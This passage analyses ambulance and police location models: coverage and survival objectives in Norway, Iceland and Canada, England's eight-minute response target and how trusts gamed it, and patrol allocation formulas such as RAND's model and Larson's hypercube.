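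van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues (2019), in *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway*, applied expected coverage to Vestfold, a region southwest of Oslo. The local hospital trust served about 231,000 people there from five bases, with thirteen ambulances by day and eight at night. The researchers, three of whom worked for the trust, divided the region into squares of one kilometre and weighted each by its most urgent ambulance assignments from 2013 to 2016, nearly 38,000 in all. A call counted as covered if an ambulance could arrive within Norway's targets of 12 minutes in urban areas and 25 in rural ones.

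If an ambulance were always available at every base, the existing bases would cover 93.5 percent of calls and the best five sites would cover 97.5 percent. Four of the existing bases were already close to those sites. The model moved the northernmost base, in the town of Holmestrand, west to reach a large rural area that no base covered. Holmestrand would still count as covered because its population was below 10,000, the cutoff under which the official guidelines classed a town as rural. An ambulance that took 24 minutes to come from another base would therefore be on time.

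The trust found longer waits in Holmestrand unacceptable. It already treated the town as urban, as did the region's residents. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to 7,000, only 13 more of the 1,472 squares counted as urban, nine of them around Holmestrand, but the best site for the fifth base moved much closer to the town.

The cutoff also determines when the existing Holmestrand base gets an ambulance. The researchers added ambulances one at a time for three levels of demand. The results compare with the number actually on duty as follows.

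| Population cutoff for urban areas | Night (8 ambulances, 15% busy) | Evening (10 ambulances, 35% busy) | Day (13 ambulances, 50% busy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Yes, the 8th | No, it would get the 11th | No, it would get the 15th |
| 7,000 | Yes, the 5th | Yes, the 7th | Yes, the 11th |

Holmestrand has an ambulance only at night under the official definition, but around the clock under the trust's. The paper suggests opening a temporary northern base whenever enough ambulances are free. This would use the fleet well, but it would not guarantee cover, because the base would close at the busiest times.

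The published figures also show that a guarantee would reduce expected coverage only slightly. By day, the thirteenth ambulance goes to Horten, a larger town, and adds 1.29 percentage points of expected coverage. The fifteenth goes to Holmestrand and adds 0.91 points, and it would add at least as much if it were placed earlier in the sequence. Sending the thirteenth ambulance to Holmestrand instead would therefore reduce expected coverage by at most 0.38 points, or fewer than four urgent calls in every thousand. The same calculation for the evening gives 0.37 points. The model leaves Holmestrand without an ambulance for most of the day for a gain that is probably smaller than the errors in its travel times.

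The headline gain of four points also calls for some caution, because it assumes that the relocated northern base always has an ambulance. When the researchers allowed for busy crews and kept the official cutoff, the model opened that base only if there were at least nine ambulances at night, thirteen in the evening or nineteen by day, more than the trust had on duty at any of those times. Moving the base west would also have raised the average response time across the region, because the base would have been farther from the people of Holmestrand.

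The trust was right to question a definition that counted a 24-minute wait in a town as good service. But lowering the cutoff helped one group outside the cities and left another worse off. The people in the uncovered area to the west would have gained from the original plan, and the paper records no objection on their behalf. With the lower cutoff, the model covers the large rural area in the northwest only when it has seven bases to place.

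### People outside the limit

The Vestfold model treated a call one minute outside the limit the same as a call thirty minutes outside it. Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues (2023), in *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland*, tested whether this matters in a country where most people live in the southwest and few live elsewhere. They compared maximal covering with a "fringe sensitive" model, which both maximizes coverage and minimizes the total response time of the calls left uncovered. Placing a base closer to people it still cannot reach in time therefore improves the second model's result. The researchers gave coverage a weight of 1 and the response time of uncovered calls a weight of 1,000.

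The study used 45,394 top-priority incidents from December 2015 to August 2022 and 21 airports and airstrips as possible bases. It ran each model for one, two and three bases and for response times of 45, 60 and 75 minutes, with and without the existing base at Reykjavík Airport fixed in place. The two models gave different bases in seven of the eighteen combinations.

Four of the seven cases matter little, because they involve three bases that together reach all or nearly all incidents. The difference is clearest with two bases and a 45-minute limit. Maximal covering put the second base at Sauðárkrókur in the north, which left the east of the country largely uncovered. The fringe sensitive model put it at Grímsstaðir, farther east. With a 60-minute limit, which the researchers considered more likely, both models gave the same sites, Húsafell and Grímsstaðir, which covered 97 percent of incidents,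 so the fairer model did not reduce coverage.

Grímsstaðir is a farm settlement with a very harsh climate and few services, and moving the Reykjavík base would be expensive. The researchers concluded that an "efficient and fair" plan would keep Reykjavík and add a base at either Akureyri or Egilsstaðir. Adding Akureyri, in the north, would put 94.2 percent of incidents within 60 minutes, compared with 88.5 percent for Egilsstaðir, in the east, a difference of nearly 2,600 incidents in the data. But Akureyri already has a 110-bed hospital, while advanced emergency care is scarce in the east. Calling both options fair leaves the hardest choice open, because someone who wants to reach the most incidents would choose Akureyri, while someone who puts need first could reasonably choose Egilsstaðir.

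Coverage also means something different for helicopters than for road ambulances, which answered 97 percent of the incidents in the data. A person outside the helicopter's limit may get a road ambulance quickly but may be far from a hospital that can treat a stroke or a serious injury. Gunnarsson and colleagues recognized that a helicopter adds little close to a major hospital, so they ran the models again without incidents within 10 or 30 kilometres of the national hospital in Reykjavík. The choice of one or two bases did not change. The Icelandic authorities had said they intended to put the country's first dedicated helicopter ambulance base in the southwest, where most people live.

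How a model measures the wait of uncovered people can matter as much as whether it measures it at all. He and colleagues gave equal weight to coverage within 15 minutes and to a short average response time for calls outside that limit. The average has a flaw that the Icelandic total avoids. Suppose two calls are uncovered, one at 16 minutes and one at 30, for an average of 23. If a new station brings the closer call within the limit, the average for uncovered calls rises to 30. The equity score gets worse although one person is better off and nobody waits longer.

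### Counting survivors

Coverage and response time are both proxy measures. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, proposed replacing them with the expected number of survivors:

maximize a₁s(t₁) + a₂s(t₂) + … + aₙs(tₙ)

The function s(t) is the probability that a patient survives if the ambulance takes t minutes, and tᵢ is the response time to area i from the nearest station in use. They took these probabilities from studies of cardiac arrest outside hospital, where the effect of delay is best known. One such study, from Ontario, gives

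s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t))

On this curve, 34 percent of patients would survive if help arrived instantly, 15 percent if it took 4 minutes, under 5 percent if it took 9 minutes, and fewer than one in a thousand if it took 25 minutes.

Counting lives saved works against the village, despite its very long wait of 25 minutes. If all 1,000 calls in the two-site example were cardiac arrests, an ambulance at site X would save about 136 people and one at site Y about 46. Moving the ambulance from X to Y would save between four and five more villagers, but about 95 more people in the town would die.

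The reason is partly population and partly the shape of the survival curve, which is steep at first and then nearly flat. Cutting a response from 4 minutes to 3 saves about 170 times as many cardiac arrest patients as cutting it from 25 to 24. If the aim is a low average response time, the two reductions count equally, and Y becomes the better site once the village has more than 281 calls to the town's 900. If the aim is survival, the village would need more than 2,100 calls, over twice as many as the town. A survival objective can therefore favor dense areas more strongly than an average does.

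Erkut and colleagues tested their objective in Edmonton, Canada, with 16 possible stations. In their simplest models, maximizing coverage produced up to 7.7 percent fewer survivors than the best plan, and minimizing the average response time produced up to 23.5 percent fewer. Adding a ninth station to the coverage model even reduced the number of survivors, because the new plan brought distant areas just inside the limit by lengthening some very short trips. This evidence strongly supports the argument against a fixed limit. On the Ontario curve, a 9-minute response is far worse than an immediate one and hardly better than a 10-minute one, yet a 9-minute limit counts the immediate and 9-minute responses as equal and the 10-minute response as a failure.

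The survival objective's advantage over coverage nearly vanished, however, as the models became more realistic. When both models allowed for busy ambulances and variable travel times, the survival objective produced more survivors in 43 of 126 tests, fewer in 32 and the same number in 51. Once travel times vary, the chance of arriving within the limit falls gradually with distance, much as survival does. *Coverage, survivability or response time* (2016) compared three objectives by simulation and found stronger support for the survival objective, which did best on both survival and coverage.

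Two other results from Edmonton are weaker than they look. Erkut and colleagues reported that a tenth station would save 15 more lives a year, but the true number is probably much lower, because they applied the cardiac arrest survival curve to every urgent call and most urgent calls are not cardiac arrests. They also found that three survival curves led to the same choice of stations, and inferred that the curve's exact shape matters little. But one of the three was another divided by two, and halving every probability cannot change which plan is best, so they compared only two distinct shapes.

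### What the survival curve leaves out

In Calgary in 2004, about 17 percent of top-priority calls involved chest pain, cardiac arrest or other heart problems. The ten most common other categories, which included breathing problems, traffic accidents and falls, accounted for another 62 percent. Erkut and colleagues acknowledge that they had no survival curves for these categories, which researchers would need to develop. They argue that the chance of recovery declines gradually with time in each category.

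If that is right, using cardiac arrest alone biases the result towards the town. A patient who bleeds slowly may lose little in the first ten minutes and a great deal between the tenth and the twenty-fifth. An ambulance at Y could save more of these patients in the villages than one at X would save in the town, even though fewer people live in the villages. With a full set of curves, the model might still select X, but the margin could be much smaller than 136 to 46.

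Stroke raises another problem, because patients may need treatment that only a hospital can give. A nearby ambulance station does not help much if the hospital is an hour away. Luo (2022), in *Measuring and Optimizing Accessibility to Emergency Medical Services*, studied both the ambulance's trip to the patient and the trip to the hospital in Wuhan, China, and found that places with good access to an ambulance did not always have good access to a hospital.

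Ambulances also have benefits that a count of survivors leaves out. A farmer with a broken hip will probably live whether the crew takes 9 minutes or 25, but will spend the extra 16 minutes in pain. Each of those minutes matters about equally, so the average response time reflects pain relief better than the survival curve does. Many people who never call an ambulance also value knowing that one would come within a reasonable time. A limit on the longest wait gives them that reassurance, whereas a low regional average does not.

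The models also assume that the ambulance has to bring the treatment. Erkut and colleagues describe a study of casinos whose security officers learned to use defibrillators. Of the patients who received a shock within three minutes of collapsing, 74 percent survived, compared with 49 percent of those who received one later. For cardiac arrest, a village 25 minutes from the nearest ambulance would probably gain more from a defibrillator and some trained residents than from moving the ambulance to site Y.

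### The price of a rural guarantee

The case for efficiency is that ambulances should save as many people as they can. Erkut and colleagues add that equal access is hard to criticize in principle but implies that lives have different values in different places, because saving one can cost much more in the country. A service that spends ten times as much to save a villager as to save someone in town is in effect letting other people in town die, because the same money could have saved them.

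The phrase "different values" can also apply to placing the ambulance at X, where someone who has a cardiac arrest in the town has about one chance in seven of surviving and someone in the village has less than one in a thousand. Counting every life equally and giving every person an equal chance are both ways of treating people as equals, but here they require different sites.

Other arguments for a guarantee are more practical. Villagers help to pay for the ambulance, and they have fewer alternatives when it is far away, while a neighbor in town may drive a patient to the hospital in minutes. Rural needs can also be more serious than the number of calls suggests. He et al. report that more than half of American road deaths in 2015 occurred in rural areas, where the death rate per mile travelled was 2.6 times the urban rate. And because the objective adds up calls, the same small places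 are disadvantaged every time the planner runs the model.

One reply is that people who choose to live far from town accept a slower ambulance along with cheaper land. This is somewhat persuasive for a retired couple who move to the country, but much less so for children or farm workers, and it doesn't apply to people who are only passing through. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 residents, expected 2.4 million tourists in 2023, many of whom would drive on unfamiliar gravel roads.

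How far to go depends on the loss elsewhere, which varies enormously from place to place. In the two-site example, if every call is a cardiac arrest, moving the only ambulance to the village means about 21 lives lost in the town for each one saved in the village, which few people would defend. In Vestfold, keeping an ambulance in Holmestrand around the clock would add fewer than four late responses per thousand urgent calls, which seems a small loss for a town to have its own cover. In Wuhan, Luo found that narrowing the gap between urban and rural areas reduced the total number of people covered, with most of the loss in the city.

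A planner can measure this trade-off before people debate it by running the model twice, once with a maximum distance or travel time for everyone and once without, as Church and ReVelle did in 1974. Comparing the results shows how many people the limit would help, how many would wait longer because of it, and where both groups live.

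## Ambulance response-time targets and what services did to meet them

In 1996 the British government set England's ambulance services a response-time limit like those in coverage models. By March 2001 each service had to reach 75 percent of its Category A calls, which were for possibly life-threatening emergencies, within eight minutes. The target was formally a constraint, but most services were well short of it, and they treated it as the objective once their chief executives' jobs depended on it.

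### Where eight minutes came from

When the National Health Service (NHS) took over ambulances from local councils in 1974, it found that response times varied from place to place for no good reason. The government then set national standards based on a consultancy study (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Half of all emergency calls were to get a response within seven minutes in metropolitan areas and within eight elsewhere. The 1996 target raised the share to 75 percent for life-threatening calls and used the eight-minute limit, which had already been a standard for all kinds of emergencies for two decades.

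The medical argument for the target was based on cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. Bevan and Hamblin describe a Scottish study of cardiac arrests between 1991 and 1998 in which crews reached the patient within 14 minutes. Six percent of these patients survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that between 8 and 10 percent would have survived if crews had arrived in eight or five minutes. The Department of Health claimed that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 people under 75 each year.

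This is a good argument for speed, but not for eight minutes over seven or nine, and it applies to very few patients. *Ambulance Response Programme*, a University of Sheffield evaluation (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017), put cardiac arrests at 0.6 percent of emergency calls. By 2015 the eight-minute target covered about half of all calls, roughly 80 for every cardiac arrest.

The evidence that faster responses saved other patients was weak. Turner and colleagues cite a British study of 12,319 people with apparently life-threatening emergencies, which found no difference in death rates when the response took longer than eight minutes. An American study found a benefit only for responses under four minutes. Such studies can miss a real benefit if crews hurry most to the patients most likely to die. Still, services had no good evidence that reaching a typical Category A patient in eight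 minutes instead of nine would save a life.

### Real gains and altered times

In 2000–01 only three of England's 32 ambulance trusts, the NHS bodies that run the service, met the target. From 2002 the government gave each trust a public rating of zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65 percent of Category A calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met the target. London's trust went from reaching 40 percent of Category A calls in time to just over 75 percent.

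Some gains came from better management, as in Essex, where new managers improved staffing, bought vehicles and trained practitioners to treat more people at home. Other reported gains were false. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found that one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight, so they checked the data from every trust.

The number of calls normally falls gradually as response times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. Where the inspectors saw a jump, they fitted a trend to the calls that took seven to eight minutes and used it to predict how many should have taken eight to nine. They concluded that about a third of trusts had altered times by hand. One trust had a large spike at exactly eight minutes. Another had a spike at every whole minute, but only because its staff were rounding times.

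The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections to response times had raised a trust's score by no more than 6 percentage points, while performance had improved by up to 20. Altered times therefore don't explain most of the improvement. But Bevan and Hamblin worried more about when the clock started and which calls counted as Category A, which the estimate doesn't cover. Trusts decided for themselves how to categorise calls, and the share they put in Category A varied fivefold.

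Reclassifying a few calls could raise a service's score substantially. Suppose a service reaches 700 of 1,000 Category A calls in time, a score of 70 percent. If it moves 67 of the 300 late calls to a lower category, its score rises to 75 percent, although no patient gets help any sooner. Staff at many trusts alleged that this happened, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, a national audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category after the job was done. Another audit found that control room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 Category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders about three years earlier.

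### Starting and stopping the clock

Services originally started the clock once the call-taker had the details of the emergency. In April 2008 the government moved the start to the moment the call reached the control room. According to the public spending watchdog's report *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (National Audit Office, 2011), services then had to respond 90 seconds faster on average to meet the target as often as before. Yet the share of Category A calls reached in time fell only from 77.1 to 74.3 percent. London's ambulance service was soon answering 95 percent of its calls within five seconds, up from 40 percent five years earlier.

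The stricter clock was good for callers in that respect, but it also gave dispatchers a strong reason to send a vehicle before they knew what was wrong. Many services sent several vehicles and cancelled those no longer needed. In 2009–10 they allocated more than one vehicle to 49 percent of incidents. They mobilized over 10 million vehicles for 6.4 million incidents and cancelled more than 2 million before they arrived.

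The practice continued. The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017) counted 3.7 million vehicles that services sent out and then stood down in 2015–16. Some patients need more than one crew, but the share of incidents in which trusts stood vehicles down ranged from 4 to 46 percent, far too widely for differences between patients to explain.

A vehicle could also stop the clock even if it couldn't take the patient to hospital. Services used cars and motorcycles because they get through traffic quickly, and a paramedic in a car can begin treatment. But in a presentation, Janette Turner, who led the Sheffield evaluation, listed sending cars to "stop the clock" as a harmful practice, along with long waits for a vehicle that could carry the patient (Turner, 2017). Until January 2016, a defibrillator could also stop the clock if it was merely available. The West Midlands service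 reported that its score fell by 1 percent when staff had to confirm that the defibrillator was at the patient's side.

A second target limited the use of cars by requiring that a suitable vehicle reach patients who needed transport within 19 minutes in 95 percent of cases. But managers could still have reason to choose the wrong response. Suppose a service can send a stroke patient either a car that arrives in seven minutes, followed by an ambulance at 25 minutes, or only an ambulance, which arrives in nine. The first option meets only the eight-minute target, and the second meets only the 19-minute target. The patient needs a hospital and is much better off with the ambulance alone, but a manager worried about the eight-minute score would prefer to send the car.

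### Rural and less urgent patients

Some staff alleged that trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside into densely populated areas, where they could reach most calls within eight minutes. A maximal covering model would produce the same arrangement. In 2009–10 services met the target in a quarter of the most rural health areas, compared with nearly two thirds of the most urban. This gap does not prove the allegation, because longer distances could produce it even if no ambulance had moved. But the target did little to close the gap. If a fifth of a trust's calls came from villages, the trust could be late for every one of them and still meet the target by reaching 94 percent of the others in time.

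In each of the six years to 2009–10, the national figure was between 74.0 and 77.1 percent, close to the required 75 percent. This is roughly what Laufer and colleagues would expect if the target acted as a constraint.

The target for less urgent calls, Categories B and C, counted for less in the star ratings. It required trusts to reach 95 percent of these calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones. Between 2001–02 and 2003–04, the number of trusts that met the Category A target rose from 13 to 22, while the number that met the target for B and C fell from 18 to 11.

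From 2012 the service divided calls into Red 1 (the most time-critical), Red 2 (other possibly life-threatening conditions) and Green (everything else, including abdominal pain and minor wounds). The eight-minute target covered both Red groups. Trusts agreed local targets for Green calls, which made up about half of the total, and met only 11 of the 33 in 2015–16. The auditors warned that sending several vehicles to Red calls could lengthen the wait for Green patients, and recommended that the NHS publish Green performance too.

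### The defense of targets

Bevan and Hamblin describe all this gaming and still defend targets, mainly by comparing the four countries of the United Kingdom. All four adopted the eight-minute target, but only England publicly ranked its services and penalized failure. In 2005–06 Scotland and Wales reached less than 60 percent of the calls covered by the target in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51 percent. Wales spent more per resident on ambulances than rural English services did and got worse results. The Welsh government responded by lowering the goal to 65 percent and then to 60.

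The services also differed in management and equipment, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But England would still be well ahead if the full 6 points for altered times were deducted from its result, and Welsh auditors found that different definitions of Category A explained almost none of the gap with Wales. The pressure very probably shortened waits. It also made failure visible in England, where newspapers reported which trusts had failed, whereas the only figure that Bevan and Hamblin could find for Northern Ireland was in a written answer in the House of Lords.

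They argue that if a target gives no one a reason to cheat, it is unlikely to be taken seriously, so governments should check for gaming instead of giving up on targets. This is persuasive about altered records. But accurate records would not have corrected the choice of eight minutes, and an honest manager would still have had a reason to send the car to the stroke patient.

No one knows whether the faster responses saved many lives. Bevan and Hamblin suggested also counting how many cardiac arrest patients regained a pulse, which would have helped to show whether shorter recorded times benefited patients. England introduced national measures of cardiac arrest outcomes only in 2011.

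### The Ambulance Response Programme

By 2015–16 only one trust, West Midlands, met both the eight-minute and 19-minute targets. The trusts' workload had grown by 30 percent in four years but their income by only 16 percent, so changing the targets could solve only part of the problem. NHS England, which oversees the health service, began testing changes in 2015 and commissioned Turner and colleagues to evaluate them.

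The first change gave call-takers up to three minutes, instead of one, to find out what was wrong before the clock started. They asked three quick questions to identify patients who might be in cardiac arrest, and dispatchers still sent help to those patients immediately. Four services that began in October 2015 formed the main trial group, and four others continued as before. The evaluators compared weekly data from October 2014 to April 2016, allowing for the season, the number of calls and the hours crews lost waiting at hospitals.

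The share of Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the comparison services. Turner and colleagues call this a real gain, because dispatchers in the trial also waited longer before sending a vehicle. But the median wait for a Red 2 patient, measured from when the call connected, did not change. Starting the clock later improves the score without helping the patient if the ambulance arrives at the same time as before.

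After the change, dispatchers allocated 6 fewer vehicles per 100 Red 2 incidents and 12 fewer per 100 incidents in the main Green category. Extending the change to all of England would avoid about 10,000 allocations a week. The time within which 95 percent of Red 2 patients got help fell by almost three minutes, and nobody reported a serious incident linked to the change. However, the median wait for patients in the main Green category rose by two and a half minutes.

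The second change, which three services tested from April 2016, replaced the call categories. The first version put more than 70 percent of calls into a single "Amber" group, which gave dispatchers too little help in deciding which calls to prioritise. A revised version in October had four categories, and only 6 to 11 percent of calls required a response within eight minutes. For patients in the two middle categories who went to hospital, the clock stopped only when the vehicle that carried them reached the scene, so the earlier arrival of a car no longer stopped it.

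Across all emergency calls, the median wait for the first vehicle rose by two to three minutes. The median time until a patient reached hospital fell slightly in two services and did not change in the third. One would expect this pattern if some of the earlier first arrivals had mainly served to stop the response-time clock.

This evidence is weaker than the first trial's because the new categories left no comparable services to act as controls. Turner and colleagues concede that they cannot say whether the new system is better or worse, "only that it is different", and they could not measure its effect on survival. In Yorkshire the slowest rural responses improved relative to urban ones, but in the South West the gap between typical rural and urban response times widened slightly.

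When the West Midlands ambulance service replaced cars with ambulances, more patients got a vehicle that could take them to hospital. But ambulances cost more than cars, so the same budget paid for fewer vehicles. The service then reached a smaller share of its most urgent patients within eight minutes.

In July 2017 the government authorized the new system for all of England (Parallel Parliament, 2017). Sir Bruce Keogh, NHS England's medical director, said it would end the culture of "hitting the target but missing the point" (Public Finance, *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*).

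### What averages and percentiles reward

A group of ambulance staff, managers, researchers and patient representatives recommended that services report both the mean and the 90th percentile response time for every category. The 90th percentile is the time within which nine out of ten patients get a response.

Suppose ten patients wait 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 12, 20 and 40 minutes, and the service can make only one improvement.

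| Improvement | Reached within 8 min | Mean (min) | 90th percentile (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 11.8 | 20 |
| One wait falls from 9 to 8 | 70% | 11.7 | 20 |
| One wait falls from 7 to 4 | 60% | 11.5 | 20 |
| One wait falls from 20 to 14 | 60% | 11.2 | 14 |
| One wait falls from 40 to 25 | 60% | 10.3 | 20 |

Only the first improvement, which saves a single minute, counts toward the eight-minute target. Every minute counts equally in the mean, so a service judged on the mean would do best to help the patient who waits 40 minutes. A service judged on the 90th percentile would do best to help the ninth patient. The tenth patient could wait four hours without changing the 90th percentile, but the mean would rise to almost 32 minutes, which is a good reason to publish both measures.

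The cut from 7 minutes to 4 does not rank first on any of the three measures. If all ten patients were in cardiac arrest, it would be by far the best choice, because on the Ontario survival curve it doubles the patient's chance of survival from 7.5 to 15 percent.

Services also gain less from small changes to their records under the new measures. In this example, changing one response time from nine minutes to eight raises the old score by ten percentage points but lowers the mean by only six seconds.

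Neither figure accounts for where patients live, so the slowest tenth could all come from the same few valleys. The ambulance law in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate addresses this directly by requiring a network of stations from which crews can normally reach any emergency on a public road within 15 minutes' drive. This requirement resembles the set covering model. It limits driving time but does not ensure that an ambulance is free to make the trip.

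### Standards and performance since 2017

The table compares England's 2017 standards with the response times that two of the trial services, South Western and Yorkshire, had achieved under the revised categories. The trial figures for Categories 2 and 3 cover calls that were expected to need transport.

| Category and examples | Standard: mean (min) | Standard: 90th percentile (min) | Trial: mean (min) | Trial: 90th percentile (min) |
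|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cardiac arrest, choking | 7 | 15 | 7 and 7 | 13 and 12 |
| 2: stroke, probable heart attack | 18 | 40 | 21 and 16 | 54 and 28 |
| 3: less serious burns and injuries | none | 120 | 47 and 37 | 118 and 86 |
| 4: non-urgent problems | none | 180 | 80 and 80 | 193 and 188 |

The standards are close to the response times the trial services were already achieving, which suggests that feasibility influenced the numbers at least as much as medical evidence did. That is sensible for a service with a fixed budget, but it means the 18-minute standard is not evidence that a stroke becomes more dangerous at that point.

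Category 2 matters most to the public because it contains about half of all incidents. Its national mean response time exceeded an hour and a half in December 2022, according to NHS England's statistics, and was about 50 minutes over the year to March 2023. Two years later the annual mean was about 35 minutes, still nearly twice the standard. Much of the delay came from ambulances queuing outside hospitals, which a response-time standard cannot prevent because crews have to wait until the hospital can take their patients. Turner and colleagues had counted 606,000 hours lost in this way in 2016.

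The government kept the 18-minute standard but in 2023 added a temporary goal of 30 minutes, much as Wales had once relaxed its own goal. NHS England's planning framework cuts the temporary goal to 25 minutes for 2026–27 and returns it to 18 by the end of 2028–29. A temporary goal gives managers an achievable target, but a service that meets the 25-minute goal will still take seven minutes longer, on average, to reach a stroke patient than the standard allows.

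## Police patrol allocation formulas

Police cars patrol between calls, while ambulances wait for the next one. Patrol may deter crime or reassure people, but it may also lead to stops that residents resent. Dividing police cars among districts therefore allocates both patrol and responses to calls. For decades, many departments used formulas that predicted neither how long callers would wait nor how much patrol a street would get.

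### Hazard formulas

O. W. Wilson, an American police administrator, developed perhaps the best-known "hazard" formula in the late 1930s. The planner weights each factor, from serious crimes to the number of doors and windows to check, by its importance, and each precinct gets officers by the rule

share of officers = (h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + … + hₙsₙ) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Here s₁ is the precinct's share of the city's total for the first factor, and h₁ is that factor's weight. Chaiken (1975), in *Patrol Allocation Methodology for Police Departments*, tried the rule on an imaginary city with three precincts. The first five rows below come from that example, and the last row shows how the work would divide if every incident took the same time.

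| | Precinct A | Precinct B | Precinct C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent outdoor crimes | 280 | 500 | 900 |
| Other serious crimes | 700 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| Other calls | 6,000 | 20,000 | 56,000 |
| Officers, if all three factors have equal weight | 13.1% | 28.2% | 58.7% |
| Officers, if the weights are 7, 2 and 1 | 15.4% | 29.4% | 55.2% |
| Share of all incidents | 7.9% | 24.8% | 67.3% |

If a chief raises the weight on violent crime from 1 to 7 to give it priority, the formula takes officers away from Precinct C, which has the most violence. Precinct C has 54 percent of the violent crimes but 68 percent of the other calls, so it loses officers whenever weight moves from those calls to violent crime. Chaiken thought this could happen in many cities, because high-crime areas often have an even larger share of a city's ordinary calls than of its crime.

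The weights also don't change the work officers have to do. Officers must answer a minor call even if the chief considers it unimportant, and while they do so they are unavailable for a violent one. With either set of weights, precinct C gets a smaller share of the officers than of the incidents. Chaiken advised departments not to use hazard formulas for any purpose, but *Patrol Car Allocation Model* (Chaiken and Walker, 1985) reports that they were still widely popular ten years later.

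A workload formula replaces the importance weights with the hours that each kind of incident takes. This at least has a clear objective, to keep all officers equally busy. But some of the data depend on where officers already are, which creates a feedback loop. A well-staffed district makes more arrests, the arrests raise its measured workload, and the formula then assigns it more officers. Chaiken also noticed the reverse problem, that a commander who reduces crime loses officers as a result.

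### The Patrol Car Allocation Model

RAND's Patrol Car Allocation Model of 1975 was a computer program intended to replace both kinds of formula, and more than 40 police departments had used it by 1984. It treats each district as a queue. The first step is to find a, the average number of cars busy with calls:

a = calls per hour × hours per call

If calls arrive at random and there are c cars, the standard formula for the chance that a caller finds them all busy is

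P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

and the average wait for a free car is P × (time per call) / (c − a). The program then adds a travel time from the square-root law.

In Chaiken's example, a district has two calls an hour and each takes half an hour, so one car is busy on average. With two cars on duty, a third of callers would find both busy, and the average wait would be ten minutes. Officers typically spent between 45 and 65 percent of their time on other things, such as processing arrests, meals and vehicle repairs. If they spent half their time this way, the district would need four cars to provide even this level of service.

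The program can find the fewest cars needed to meet a limit, such as no more than 10 percent of calls waiting. It can also divide a fixed number of cars to get the "best" result. Walker lists three definitions of "best" that the user can choose from: the smallest share of calls that wait, the shortest average wait for calls of a given priority, or the shortest average response time.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose ten cars serve two districts, a quiet one with two calls an hour and a busy one with eight. Each call takes half an hour, and the cars have no other work.

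| Cars in quiet and busy districts | Calls that wait, quiet | Calls that wait, busy | Calls that wait, both | Average wait, quiet (min) | Average wait, busy (min) | Average wait, both (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 33% | 6% | 11% | 10.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 and 7 | 9% | 14% | 13% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 and 6 | 2% | 28% | 23% | 0.2 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

A workload formula would give the allocation in the first row, where every car is busy half of the time. Callers in the quiet district would then wait more than twenty times as long as those in the busy one, because a large group of cars handles several calls at once much better than a small one. Moving one car to the quiet district makes the two waits almost equal and gives the lowest average wait. However, the first row is best if the aim is to minimize the number of callers who have to wait.

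A planner can find the lowest average wait by starting with the fewest cars that can keep up with the calls, two in the quiet district and five in the busy one, and then adding each remaining car where it saves the most waiting. The next two cars go to the busy district. The last goes to the quiet district, where it saves about 17 minutes of waiting per hour, compared with 7 in the busy one. A limit of 10 percent in both districts would require three cars in the quiet district and eight in the busy one, one more than the city has.

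The program sorts calls into three levels of priority, and callers at a lower level wait until everyone above them has a car. This shifts waiting from higher-priority callers to lower-priority ones without reducing the average. If the quiet district has two cars and half of its calls are urgent, urgent callers wait an average of 6.7 minutes and the rest 13.3, and the overall average is still 10. Somebody has to decide which calls are urgent, and Chaiken found that in some departments the dispatcher used personal judgment.

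Chaiken and Walker acknowledged that, with the same number of car-hours, no allocation can be better than another in every part of a city at every hour. The user therefore has to inspect the results and choose.

### Larson's hypercube model

The Patrol Car Allocation Model gives averages for a whole district, which can hide a neighborhood where cars are always slow to arrive. Richard Larson's hypercube model, developed from 1971, divides the district into small areas, typically a few city blocks each. It treats each car as either free or busy, so three cars have eight possible combinations, which can be drawn as the corners of a cube. Fifteen cars have 32,768 combinations, the corners of a "hypercube". The program calculates how often each combination occurs and which car would answer a call from each area.

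A planner can then see the travel time to every small area and the workload of every car. A car in the middle of a district is usually busier than one at the edge, even if their beats produce the same number of calls, because dispatchers send it to cover for more of its neighbors. Boston used the model to redraw its patrol areas in 1973, and at least twenty other cities used it within two years.

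Chaiken estimated that when patrol cars are busy about 60 percent of the time, a car from another beat will typically answer between 50 and 70 percent of calls. A city that wants officers to know their neighborhood may therefore have to keep some cars free or let beats overlap. Walker warned that a department generally cannot, at the same time, balance workloads, equalize response times, minimize the average response time and keep officers in their own beats.

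### What the models count as demand

Both models measure demand mainly by calls. The Patrol Car Allocation Model also uses crime rates, but unreported crimes count in neither figure. If people stop calling because they distrust the police or expect nobody to come, their district appears to need fewer cars.

The model also omits the harm that policing can do. It counts an unjustified stop only as time when a car is unavailable. The number of calls doesn't show whether residents want fewer patrols or a different kind.

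Chaiken explained that the program left out deterrence and arrests because there was "no known way to estimate them". That is a good reason, but omitting them gave response time more prominence than anyone had shown it deserved. In a study of one-officer patrol cars in New York, Green and Kolesar describe speed of response to emergency calls as the most common measure in mathematical work on patrol.

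The program does report how much patrol an allocation would provide:

passes per hour at any point = patrol speed × free cars / miles of street

It treats this as something a department might want more of, without estimating what residents would gain.

### The Kansas City experiment

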